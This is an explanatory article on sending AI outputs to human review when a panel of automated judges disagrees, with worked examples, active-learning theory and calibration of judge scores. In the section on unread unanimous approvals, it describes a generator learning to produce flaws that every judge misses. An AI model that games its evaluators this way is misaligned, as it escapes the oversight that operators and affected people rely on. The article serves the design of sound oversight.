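# Sending AI outputs to human review when automated evaluators disagree

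## How a review pipeline triggered by disagreement works

Escalation by disagreement is a method for deciding which of an AI system's outputs a person should check. Companies use such systems to write code, draft plans and handle requests in quantities too large for staff to read, so automated checks come first. The system that produces the outputs is the generator, and each plan, answer or action it proposes is a candidate until it is accepted or rejected. A panel of several automated evaluators, often called judges, assesses each candidate. An escalation rule then determines which candidates go to a human reviewer. Under a disagreement rule, the pipeline acts on the panel's verdict when the judges agree and asks a person when they do not.

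Disagreement triggers review because it reveals an error. If one judge approves a plan and another rejects it, at least one of them is wrong, and an operator can see that without knowing the right answer. Agreement doesn't rule out error, since all the judges can be wrong.

### Why people cannot read everything

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company that makes the AI model Claude, reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and the study calls human attention the bottleneck. A news report on the study, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,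 2026), highlights its finding that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond. An AI company is an extreme case, and most employers are probably well behind it. Still, the waiting time illustrates that an escalated case holds up the work until a reviewer gets to it, as well as taking up the reviewer's time.

Reviewers can be short of skill as well as time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having a human overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that long use of automated systems erodes the skills an overseer needs. Their position paper draws on research into automation in general, so it gives no figure for how much worse a tired or deskilled reviewer performs. But if they are right, a review budget (the number of candidates, or hours of work, that reviewers can handle) overstates how much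 reliable oversight an organisation gets. AI companies that monitor their own agents also reserve human audits for a small share of flagged work. At Anthropic, people audit about 50 transcripts a week, out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.

### From candidate to verdict

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, described one setting for such a pipeline, the open agency model. It splits work into separate roles, whereas much of the older discussion of AI risk pictured a single agent that holds its own goals, plans in private and then acts. In Drexler's model, people state a goal as a prompt, and diverse generative models turn it into competing plans. "Diverse, independent" mechanisms compare and evaluate the plans. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan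 in small steps, on a budget and a schedule, while further monitoring guides revisions. He has in mind large jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug. Most plans are discarded, which matters little because a generative model can always write more.

Drexler stresses that the model describes roles and relationships, and that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. A builder could therefore define separate roles but use the same underlying model for the generator and every evaluator, in which case the evaluators would not really be independent. Drexler also leaves open what should happen when the evaluators disagree, and one option is to ask a person.

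A candidate might be a plan for moving a clinic's appointment records to a new database. The generator writes the plan, perhaps with a few alternatives, and the system passes it to the panel.

A panel can combine different kinds of judges. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) lists what a realistic panel may contain: a large language model (LLM) with a general instruction to judge quality, another with a detailed marking scheme, a reward model (a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer), a safety classifier, and a deterministic verifier (an ordinary program that runs a fixed test). For the clinic's plan, the verifier might run the migration on a copy of the database and count the records at the end, while an LLM judge reads the plan for steps that would expose patient data. Zhu and colleagues set the cost of a verifier's check at a tenth of the cost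 of an LLM call.

Each judge works without seeing the others' verdicts. In a pipeline that *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes, three models from different companies, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, receive the same prepared case and judging instructions. If a request fails or returns an invalid judgment, the system retries it, up to three attempts, and keeps one valid classification per judge. Working separately matters because a judge that could read another's verdict might follow it, which would hide a real disagreement. Separate calls make the judging procedure independent, but they do not make the judges' mistakes statistically independent, a much stronger property that the arithmetic below relies on.

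Next, the system compares the verdicts. For yes-or-no votes, the simplest check is whether they all match. Numerical scores require a measure of spread and a threshold above which a candidate goes to a person. If every judge approves the clinic's plan, the system accepts it, and someone's records are moved without anyone having read the plan. If every judge rejects it, the system discards it and the generator tries again. If the judges disagree, a reviewer reads the plan, usually with the judges' comments beside it, and decides.

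Discarding a plan that every evaluator rejects is harmless when the system can generate another in a minute. It can do more harm when the output is, say, an approval of someone's benefit claim, so a designer may want people to review unanimous rejections too.

Many working systems keep this design but change what triggers escalation or where the case goes. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, a difference on any label sends the case to a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, rather than to a person. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) applies the rule to a committee of small programs that vote on which of two responses is better. The system calls an LLM judge only if the votes conflict, every program abstains, or the combined probability is close to 50%. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a judge's own confidence as the trigger. Its system starts with a cheap model and moves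 to a stronger one when the cheap model's confidence is low, and the paper proves that the verdicts it does give will match human preferences at a rate the user chooses. All of these systems save money by running the expensive check only when the cheap one looks doubtful. Human review is by far the most expensive final check, but a model used in its place may make the same mistakes as the panel.

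### A worked example with 10,000 plans

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 plans, of which 200 (2%) are flawed and 9,800 are sound. Three judges vote on each plan. Each judge catches 80% of the flawed plans and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Assume also that the judges' errors are independent among the flawed plans and among the sound ones. Within each group, the probability of any combination of votes is then the product of the probabilities of the individual votes.

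For the 200 flawed plans:

- all three judges reject: 0.8³ = 0.512, or 102.4 plans
- all three approve: 0.2³ = 0.008, or 1.6 plans
- the panel splits: 1 − 0.512 − 0.008 = 0.48, or 96 plans

For the 9,800 sound plans:

- all three judges approve: 0.95³ ≈ 0.8574, or 8,402.3 plans
- all three reject: 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1.2 plans
- the panel splits: the remaining 0.1425, or 1,396.5 plans

| Panel's votes | Flawed | Sound | Total | What happens |
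|---|---|---|---|---|
| All approve | 1.6 | 8,402.3 | 8,403.9 | accepted unread |
| Split | 96.0 | 1,396.5 | 1,492.5 | a person decides |
| All reject | 102.4 | 1.2 | 103.6 | discarded unread |

Reviewers read about 1,490 plans, 15% of the total. At ten minutes each, this would take one person roughly 250 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. About 6.4% of the plans they read are flawed, compared with 2% of the whole set, so they see 96 flawed plans instead of the 30 they would see in a random sample of the same size. The panel unanimously approves only 1.6 flawed plans, fewer than one in 5,000 of the plans it passes.

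The pipeline's value depends on the alternative. It compares very well with a single judge, who would accept 40 flawed plans and reject 490 sound ones. A majority vote is a stronger alternative because it takes no human time. It accepts a flawed plan when at least two judges miss the flaw, which happens 20.8 times (19.2 with two misses and 1.6 with three), and by the same arithmetic it rejects 71 sound plans. If the reviewers never err, which is an optimistic assumption, escalation prevents about 19 of those acceptances and 70 of those rejections, so reviewers read about 17 plans for each decision changed. That much reading is easily justified when a flaw could lose a clinic's records, but not when it would only leave a clumsy paragraph in a newsletter.

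Most of what reviewers read is false alarms, because 94% of the plans the judges disagree on are sound. Flaws are rare in this example, so the workload depends far more on the judges' 5% false-flag rate than on how well they catch flaws. If that rate fell to 1% and nothing else changed, reviewers would read about 390 plans, including the same 96 flawed ones.

### Three purposes of escalation

Operators send cases to people for different reasons, and the best cases to send depend on the reason.

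The most obvious reason for human review is to get the decision at hand right, and a review helps with that only if it changes the outcome. *READY or Not*, a study from Scale AI (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), treats this as an optimisation problem. It chooses the oversight policy with the lowest expected cost among those that reach a target reliability, then freezes that policy and tests it on cases not used to choose it. The study applied this method to 750 audits of patient records, with 16 AI systems as auditors and a policy that determined which completed audits to accept and which to escalate to a clinician. Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy working alone, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76% reliability, the slightly more accurate one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other only 29.6%. The difference came from how well the policy could pick out the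 wrong answers, which a disagreement rule must also do well.

Reviewers' verdicts can also be used as labels to improve the evaluators. Query by committee, an older machine learning method, chose training examples by disagreement for a similar reason. Zhu and colleagues show one way to use labels without retraining. They use a small labelled set to identify which judges add information that the rest of the panel doesn't, drop the redundant ones, and call specialists only on the kinds of case where they help. On LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which of two responses better follows an instruction, this raised accuracy from 66.9% with all seven judges to 73.3% with an average of about three and a half. On a set of hard mathematics problems, however, the full panel did slightly better.

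The cases reviewers learn most from are often different from the cases that most need correcting. Suppose one automated judge wrongly flags every plan that mentions a particular software library. Reviewers can discover the fault by labeling twenty of these plans. The next three hundred still need a decision, but reviewers learn nothing new from reading them.

Disputed cases alone are a poor basis for estimating how often the system errs. In the worked example, the 6.4% figure from disputed cases would overstate the generator's flaw rate threefold, and the flaw rate among accepted plans by a factor of more than 300.

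*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) compares a small model's decisions with recorded decisions on whether to approve caregivers for a home-care agency's outreach. Of 880 cases, the two disagreed on 77, both rejected 235 and both approved 568. A blinded professional scheduler reviewed all 77 disagreements, plus samples of 49 agreed rejections and 66 agreed approvals. Disagreements made up 40% of the reviewed cases but under 9% of the full set, so the analysis reweights them: each sampled approval counts as about 8.6 cases, each sampled rejection as about 4.8, and each disagreement as one. On the disagreements alone, the small model looked clearly better, since the scheduler sided with it in 48 of 77 cases. After reweighting, its false-reject rate was 2.4%, against 9.8% for the recorded decisions, but its false-approve rate was higher, at 27.3% against 19.9%. The false-approve rate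 had looked flat when measured against the larger model's labels instead of the scheduler's.

### The cases nobody reads

The scheduler could catch mistakes that both sides had made only because somebody had added cases where they agreed to the sample. A rule that selects only disagreements includes no such cases. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) illustrates this usual practice in work on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state things their sources do not support. Two people re-examined up to 100 cases in which the dataset's label and two models' verdicts did not all match. They did not re-examine cases in which all three matched, so any errors shared by the dataset and both models remained uncorrected.

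The same thing could happen among the 10,000 plans, and no record from the pipeline would reveal it. Suppose 100 of the 8,402 unanimously approved plans that we counted as sound are actually flawed, in a way that none of the three judges can detect. The judges cast the same votes, and the same 1,490 plans reach the reviewers, who find the same 96 flaws and report the same 6.4%. But the accepted plans now include about 102 flawed ones, instead of the 1.6 we calculated. We got 1.6 by cubing 0.2, which is valid only if the judges' errors are independent, and a generator optimised for the panel's approval has a good chance of finding the flaws that all three miss. However carefully the reviewers read, their verdicts will be the same in both cases, because the rule never sends them the plans that differ.

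## Where the rule comes from: active learning

Asking a person about the examples on which models disagree is an old method in active learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to train accurate models from few labels. A label is the right answer for one example, such as "spam" for an email, and a person usually has to supply it. In ordinary, passive learning, people label a random sample and the algorithm trains on it. An active learning algorithm uses the labels it already has to choose which examples from a large unlabelled pool a person should label next. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) measures success by label complexity, the number of labels an algorithm needs to reach a given error rate.

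Some early algorithms made up their own examples for people to label. Baum and Lang tried this in 1992 with a network that classified handwritten characters, but many of the generated images contained no recognisable character (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997, *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*). Query by committee avoids this problem by choosing among real examples.

### Query by committee

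In *Query by committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) trained a committee of models on the same labelled data and chose the next example to label by "maximal disagreement" among them. They analysed two toy problems, a guessing game with a hidden number and a simple neural network (a perceptron) that learns to copy another. In both, the error fell exponentially with the number of labels, much faster than with randomly chosen examples.

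Freund and colleagues then gave a more general proof, for a committee of two. Their algorithm starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which is one possible way to classify the examples. One of them, the true concept, gives every example its right label. A prior distribution states how probable each hypothesis is before any labels arrive. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Draw an unlabelled example at random.
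2. Pick two hypotheses at random, in proportion to their prior probability, from those that fit every label so far. These surviving hypotheses form the version space.
3. If the two hypotheses give the example the same label, discard it and return to step 1.
4. If they differ, ask a person for the label, and remove every hypothesis that got the example wrong.
5. Stop after a long unbroken run of agreements, and classify new examples with a hypothesis picked at random from the survivors.

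The required run is (1/ε) × ln(π²(n + 1)²/3δ) examples, where n is the number of labels so far, ε is the error rate the user will tolerate and δ is the acceptable probability that the procedure fails. With a 1% error tolerance, a 5% chance of failure and ten labels so far, the algorithm stops after about 900 agreements in a row.

Step 4 tends to remove a large part of the version space. If a fraction F of the hypotheses in it label an example one way and the rest label it the other way, two hypotheses picked at random disagree with probability 2F(1 − F). That is 50% when the version space splits evenly, but about 2% when it splits 99 to 1. So most examples that reach a person are ones that will eliminate many hypotheses, whichever label the person gives.

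### A worked example with one threshold

Freund and colleagues illustrate the idea with examples that are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. A number's true label is positive if it is at or above a hidden threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose a person has labelled 0.3 negative and 0.8 positive. The threshold must lie between them, so the version space is an interval of width 0.5. Labelling 0.1 or 0.9 would add nothing, because all the remaining thresholds agree on those points. Labelling 0.5 would cut the width to 0.2 or 0.3.

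Two thresholds picked at random from an interval of width L are L/3 apart on average, and they disagree only about numbers that fall between them. The probability that the next example goes to a person is therefore L/3. The probability that a single threshold picked at random from the interval misclassifies the next example is also L/3, because the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval.

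If the algorithm could always query the midpoint of the interval, each label would halve the error. Query by committee can only choose from the examples in the stream, but each label it requests still shrinks the interval to 60% of its width on average. Random examples mostly fall outside the interval, and after n of them are labeled, the expected error is 2/(3(n + 2)).

| Labels | Error, always asking about the midpoint | Error, query by committee | Error, random examples |
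|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.20% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 0.00003% | 0.0012% | 3.0% |

The midpoint strategy needs nine labels to bring the expected error below 0.1%, query by committee needs 12 and random labelling needs 665. The committee saves labels but still goes through many examples. Once the interval is 0.006 wide, the two hypotheses disagree about only one example in 500, and the algorithm discards the others without requesting labels.

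### Why the error falls exponentially

The general proof is based on how much information each label provides. A label provides one bit when the version space splits evenly over it, and almost nothing when nearly all the surviving hypotheses agree. As learning goes on, the surviving hypotheses agree about more of the examples in the stream, so the label of a random example provides less information. The total information in the labels of m random examples grows only with the logarithm of m, and is at most about (d + 1) × log₂(m/d) bits, where d measures how flexible the set of hypotheses is.

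Suppose each label the committee requests provides at least g bits on average (the average is 0.84 in the threshold example). Then n requested labels carry about gn bits, which cannot exceed the information in the whole stream they came from. So m must grow exponentially with n, and the runs of agreement between requests must get longer.

Long runs of agreement mean that two randomly chosen surviving hypotheses rarely disagree. The true concept is, statistically, another random survivor, so a surviving hypothesis will rarely disagree with it either, and its error is low. This is why agreement counts as evidence of correctness in query by committee, and it is the hardest step to reproduce with a panel of AI judges.

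Requested labels don't stay informative in every problem, so Freund and colleagues had to prove separately that they do for perceptrons, under some conditions on the data. In a related geometric problem, each requested label provides at least 0.67 bits of information on average, regardless of the number of dimensions.

### Testing the assumptions against a panel of judges

The guarantee assumes that the true concept is among the hypotheses, that labels are never wrong, that examples come from one fixed distribution, and that the committee changes after every label. A pipeline with fixed judges and a generator that selects its outputs can violate all of these assumptions.

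The need to update the committee is the easiest to overlook. In many pipelines, a reviewer's verdict settles the case but doesn't change the judges. The three judges that split over 1,490 of 10,000 plans would split over about as many of the next 10,000, whatever the reviewers had decided. Review still corrects individual plans, but nothing removes the faulty judges, so errors don't fall exponentially. An operator can at least partly fix this by using reviewers' verdicts to retrain or reweight the judges.

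Making sure that the truth is among the hypotheses is much harder. Query by committee draws its two members from a large set of hypotheses that includes the true one, using a prior that correctly describes how likely each hypothesis is to be true. A panel is only three or five particular models, and all of them may be wrong about the same plan. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore calls low disagreement "evidence of internal consistency, not a certificate of external correctness".

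A wrong label does lasting damage in the original algorithm, which permanently removes every hypothesis that contradicts it. Suppose the true threshold is 0.5 and a reviewer mistakenly labels 0.6 negative. Only thresholds above 0.6 remain, so the committee will agree on the wrong label for every number between 0.5 and 0.6. Later algorithms tolerate some label noise. For instance, Hanneke and Yang's method can request a label for the same example several times, and they prove that under a standard model of noise the best active method eventually needs fewer labels than passive learning. Repeated labels help much less when reviewers share a misconception than when they make random mistakes, and each one uses up some of the review budget.

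The fixed distribution matters because the stopping rule uses 900 past agreements as evidence about the next example. That is reasonable if the next example comes from the same source, but not if a generator learns which outputs all the judges approve and produces more of them.

Another example from Freund and colleagues shows how much the mix of examples matters. Suppose examples come in two kinds, each with its own hidden threshold. A learner that constructs its own questions could gain a full bit of information from every answer by asking about only one kind, but its error on the other kind would never improve. Query by committee avoids this problem only because it draws examples from the same distribution it will be tested on, so both kinds keep appearing.

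Even if all the assumptions held, the guarantee would cover only the final classifier, not the examples the algorithm discarded during training. That is enough in active learning, because nobody acts on the discarded examples. In a review pipeline, however, cases that the judges agree to approve take effect immediately, including those approved early on, when the judges were least reliable.

### The disagreement coefficient

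How many labels active learning can save depends on the problem. Theorists describe this with the disagreement region, the set of examples on which at least two surviving hypotheses differ. The CAL algorithm, named after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, requests a label for any example in that region, so it saves labels only if the region shrinks quickly as the hypotheses improve.

The disagreement coefficient measures how quickly it shrinks. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) gives the usual definition. Take all the hypotheses that differ from the true concept on at most a fraction r of examples, find the share of examples on which any two of them disagree, and divide that share by r. The coefficient is the largest value this ratio reaches (strictly, its supremum) for r above a target error ε:

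θ(ε) = sup over r > ε of Pr[DIS(B(h\*, r))] / r

Here h\* is the true concept, B(h\*, r) is the set of hypotheses within r of it and DIS is their disagreement region.

For a single threshold, the hypotheses within r of the truth are the thresholds at most r to either side of it. They disagree only inside a band of width 2r, so the disagreement coefficient is 2. Active learning does very well on problems like this.

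The result is very different if the positive examples all lie in one short interval, say of width 0.001, at an unknown place between 0 and 1. A hypothesis that puts a tiny interval somewhere else is wrong on only slightly more than 0.1% of examples. Together, the intervals in such hypotheses cover the whole line, so the disagreement region includes everything and the coefficient is about 1,000. Each negative label rules out very little until a positive example is found, which takes about 1,000 labels on average, as it would with random sampling. Hanneke and Yang cite intervals as an example where active learning is, in the worst case, essentially no better than passive learning.

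A rare flaw in a generator's output is a similar problem. If one plan in 1,000 has a kind of fault that nobody has described, a learner with no other information can do no better than to have people read plans at random. The training data of real judges includes many faulty plans, which can narrow the search a lot. This helps least with new kinds of fault.

### From committees to reward models

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, brought disagreement-based selection to reward models. They trained agents in simulated robotics and Atari games on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. An ensemble of reward models predicted which clip in each pair a person would prefer, and people saw the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues called this "a crude approximation" to measuring uncertainty, and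 found that it made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, wrote that the method improved efficiency in around three quarters of tasks.

Gleave and Irving tried a similar method on language models and found no benefit. They copied one pretrained model with 417 million parameters, gave each copy a new random final layer and fine-tuned it on a different random half of the training comparisons. The data were people's choices between pairs of machine-written summaries, mainly of Reddit posts. For each label, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human choice for the one that looked most informative, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Selecting the comparison on which the copies' predictions varied most produced a reward model no more accurate, within the margin of error, than selecting at random.

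They also tried choosing the comparisons the model was least confident about, with no more success. They explain this failure by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the answers, as when two summaries are equally good and people choose between them more or less by taste.

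A committee can tell these apart when a single confidence score cannot. Suppose two models each give a 50% probability that people will prefer summary A. The average is 50%, and the models agree. If one model gives 5% and the other 95%, the average is still 50%, but at least one of them is badly wrong, and a label will help show which. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) measures this difference with information gain, which is the entropy (the uncertainty in bits) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This is 0 bits for the pair that agrees on 50% and 0.71 bits for the pair that splits.

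The distinction also matters for human review. A reviewer can correct a judge that lacks knowledge, but on a matter of taste the reviewer only adds another opinion, and the next reviewer might well disagree.

Ensemble disagreement did not solve the problem that confidence scores had left unsolved, although in principle it should have. To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the human choices and treated its predictions as the truth, so they could measure the ensemble's error on every comparison. The correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 for an ensemble of three and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members. Even the highest correlation accounts for only 13% of the variation in error.

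Gleave and Irving suspect the ensemble members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model. Most earlier work on uncertainty had trained models from scratch, which lets them differ more. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by building an ensemble from separately pretrained models, and they note that random selection may be hard to beat on a task as narrow as judging summaries. If their explanation is right, a panel of one model with three different prompts is likely to have the same weakness.

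### What newer experiments add

Later work suggests that the weak correlation depends partly on which outputs the models are scoring. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained two reward models that differed only in their random seed, and compared their disagreement with the score of a third model, used as the standard of quality. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary outputs (−0.05), but a strong negative one (−0.70) on unusual outputs from a generator trained to provoke disagreement, so high disagreement there was a good sign of a poor output. The test didn't cover unusual outputs that both models score highly, which are more dangerous when humans review only disputes.

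The most positive result comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on choices between pairs of its own responses. For each prompt, the model generated 16 responses, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which of any two a person would choose. The algorithm then selected for feedback the pair on which those predictions varied most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, for example, the predictions varied most for "positive" and "Neutral", and least for "Positive" and "Positive sentiment". With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched conventional training on 200,000.

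Part of this gain came from updating the model as choices arrived, which improved results even when the pairs were picked at random. A reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated all the human choices and also judged the final results, so a tenfold saving with real reviewers is still a prediction.

All 100 networks used the same underlying language model, so disagreement can be useful even among networks with a shared origin, although Gleave and Irving's explanation might suggest otherwise. Asghari and colleagues deliberately made the networks vary. Each network adds its trained output to that of a fixed random network, which keeps the predictions different where data are scarce. But this variety probably can't make up for anything the shared model fails to represent, since all 100 networks would lack it.

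The design also differs from escalation in that every prompt got a label, and disagreement determined only which two responses to compare. A disagreement rule in a review pipeline decides which cases get no human review, and the DeepMind result doesn't show whether that is safe.

Other recent experiments are less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Active selection gave no consistent advantage and took about 20 times as long per round. It helped with one small model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. The selection method used a single model's uncertainty, so the result is stronger evidence against active selection in general than against committees.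 The largest model tested had seven billion parameters.

The method of estimating uncertainty may matter less than the underlying model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles, and none was consistently the best. The underlying model's size and earlier training had more effect. Ensembles of small networks on top of a fixed language model worked much better when that language model had already been trained as a reward model.

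There is also evidence that the most uncertain comparisons are the wrong ones to collect. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) gathered responses to each prompt from a pool of 30 language models, used different rules to pick two responses for comparison, and had a large language model judge each pair. They then trained a reward model and a chatbot on each data set. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points.

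| Pair selected for each prompt | Reward model | Chatbot, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| most uncertain | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| largest plausible gap in quality | 33.9 | 12.0 |

For the reward model, the difference between uncertain and random pairs was within the study's noise, but for the chatbot, uncertain pairs were clearly worse. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the wide-gap rule's success to clearer labels, since comparing a good response with a poor one gives a reliable answer, while choosing between two strong responses is often close to random. An operator who plans to retrain judges on reviewers' verdicts may therefore want to include some clear-cut cases along with the disputed ones.

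## Measuring disagreement and setting the threshold

In the worked example, three judges disagree on about 1,490 of 10,000 plans. If reviewers have time for only 500, the operator must choose which ones they read. To do so, the operator needs a measure of how much the judges disagree on each plan and an estimate of how much harm each review would prevent.

### Four measures of disagreement

The simplest measure is any dissent, which counts a candidate as disputed if at least one judge's verdict differs from the others. With a larger panel, it counts more candidates as disputed. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of sound plans and the errors are independent, a sound plan has a 14% chance of splitting a panel of three and a 51% chance of splitting a panel of 14.

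Vote entropy is higher for close splits than for lopsided ones. Each verdict given by v of n judges contributes −(v/n) × log₂(v/n) bits, and the entropy is the sum over all verdicts. Five judges who all agree score 0, a four-to-one split scores 0.72, and a three-to-two split scores 0.97. With three judges voting yes or no, every split is two to one and scores 0.92, so entropy gives no more information than whether any judge dissented. Ko (2016), in the lecture slides *Active Learning*, credits the measure to 1995 work by Dagan and Engelson.

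Some judges give a probability instead of a vote. For these, Ko's slides also list a measure from McCallum and Nigam (1998), which averages how far each judge's prediction diverges from the panel's mean prediction. It equals the information gain described in the last section. Suppose three judges put the probability that a plan is sound at 55%, 55% and 45%, and another three put it at 95%, 95% and 5%. Both panels would split two to one in a vote, but the measure is 0.006 bits for the first panel and 0.65 bits for the second.

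For numerical scores, the usual measures are the variance (the average squared distance from the panel's mean) and the range (the gap between the highest and lowest score). Scores of 8, 8 and 3 have a range of 5 and a variance of 5.6. If more judges join and also give 8, the range stays at 5, while the variance falls to 4.0 with five judges and 2.25 with ten. A variance threshold chosen for a small panel can therefore miss a single dissenting judge on a larger one. A range threshold avoids this problem, but one erratic judge can trigger it on every case.

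Neither measure takes the pass mark into account. If 6 is a pass, scores of 9.5 and 6.5 are three points apart but lead to the same decision, and scores of 6.2 and 5.8 lead to opposite ones.

Part of the spread in scores is noise, because the same judge can score the same answer differently on two runs. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, suggest that the variance between runs might be 0.0001 for an answer to "What is 2 + 2?" and 10 for an answer about effective leadership. They therefore give each new judge call to the answer with the highest variance divided by the number of calls so far, so 100 calls shared between two answers with variances of 1 and 4 would be split 20 to 80. In their tests, this method reached the same worst-case error as the nearest practical alternative with almost half as many calls.

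A panel's overall agreement rate can also mislead. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), raw agreement can substantially overstate consistency when one verdict dominates. Any two judges in the worked example agree on 90% of plans, but each approves 93.5% of plans, and two judges who approved that share at random would agree 88% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.900 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or only 0.18.

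### False disagreement from scales and offsets

Two judges can rank every candidate in the same order and still give very different scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese essays on the 1,000-point scale of a Brazilian national exam. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below, although all 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). On an essay that deserves 700, those two models would typically give 730 and 511. With a pass mark of 600, the first would pass the essay and the second would fail it, only because they differ in leniency.

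Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance implies that when each judge scores an essay once, about 42% of the variance between their scores comes from constant differences in severity and 19% from noise between runs. Only 36% comes from judges assessing that particular essay differently, which is the part an escalation rule should respond to.

One remedy is to have people score a set of anchor essays, measure each judge's average offset from the human scores and subtract it. In Sunkavalli's test, this reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167 with ten anchor essays and 160 with a hundred. Also adjusting the spread of each judge's scores reduced it to 154. Simple rescaling can't remove the remaining error. Averaging repeated calls to a judge doesn't remove its offset, since it only gives a more precise estimate of a biased score.

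Calibration can also show that evaluators disagree when their raw scores match. If the lenient and severe models both give an essay 700, their corrected scores are 670 and 889, respectively.

Some judges use only a small part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), two judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to the responses labelled as the worse of a pair. With judges like these, a rule that escalates when scores differ by three points would seldom send outputs to review. One solution is to standardize each judge's scores by subtracting that judge's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose judge A averages 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and judge B averages 6 with a standard deviation of 2. An 8 from A and a 6 from B both become 0, so the judges agree. If both give a 7, the scores become −2 for A and 0.5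 for B, which is a large difference.

This standardisation needs no human labels, but it only aligns the judges with one another. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On six of seven sets of graded criteria, JEV and all the language models gave lower ratings on average than people did. Standardised scores would hide a shared error like this, and an operator can find it only by comparing the judges' ratings with people's.

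One offset per judge, estimated from human-scored anchors, may not be enough. Sunkavalli's judges were more generous to weak essays than to strong ones on two of four sets of English essays, and the reverse was true on another set. People must also score the anchors consistently, because correcting a judge's scale cannot fix inconsistent human scores (*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, 2026).

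### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that reviewing a case costs c, that the panel's verdict is wrong with probability p, and that correcting the error would prevent harm H. If the reviewer always finds the error, a review prevents pH of harm on average, so it is worth doing when

p × H > c, or equivalently p > c / H.

If a review costs $10 and catching an error would prevent $2,000 of harm, the threshold for review is a 0.5% chance of error. Reviewers who miss some errors prevent proportionately less harm, so the threshold should be higher. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) credits this kind of cost-based threshold to Chow (1970) and Elkan (2001).

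The rule requires the probability that the panel is wrong, which entropy and variance don't provide. An operator can estimate this probability by grouping past cases with known correct verdicts by level of disagreement, then counting how often the panel was wrong in each group. In the worked example, the probability is calculated from the judges' error rates. The table uses the majority vote as the panel's verdict and shows how much harm an error must cause for a $10 review to pay for itself.

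| Judges objecting | Majority verdict | Plans | Verdict wrong | Share wrong | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | accept | 8,403.9 | 1.6 | 0.02% | $52,500 |
| 1 | accept | 1,345.9 | 19.2 | 1.4% | $701 |
| 2 | reject | 146.6 | 69.8 | 48% | $21 |
| 3 | reject | 103.6 | 1.2 | 1.2% | $846 |

Plans with one objection and plans with two have the same vote entropy, variance and range, because those measures ignore whether the majority approves or objects. But the majority is wrong on 1.4% of plans in the first group and 48% in the second. A wrong majority accepts a flawed plan in the first group and rejects a sound one in the second. Because these errors differ in both frequency and consequences, no single threshold on the amount of disagreement can suit both groups.

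Suppose accepting a flawed plan costs the clinic $2,000 and discarding a sound one wastes $40 of work. A review then prevents an average of $28.53 in losses when one judge rejects the plan and $19.05 when two do. Both amounts are more than $10, so every plan the judges disagree on is worth reviewing.

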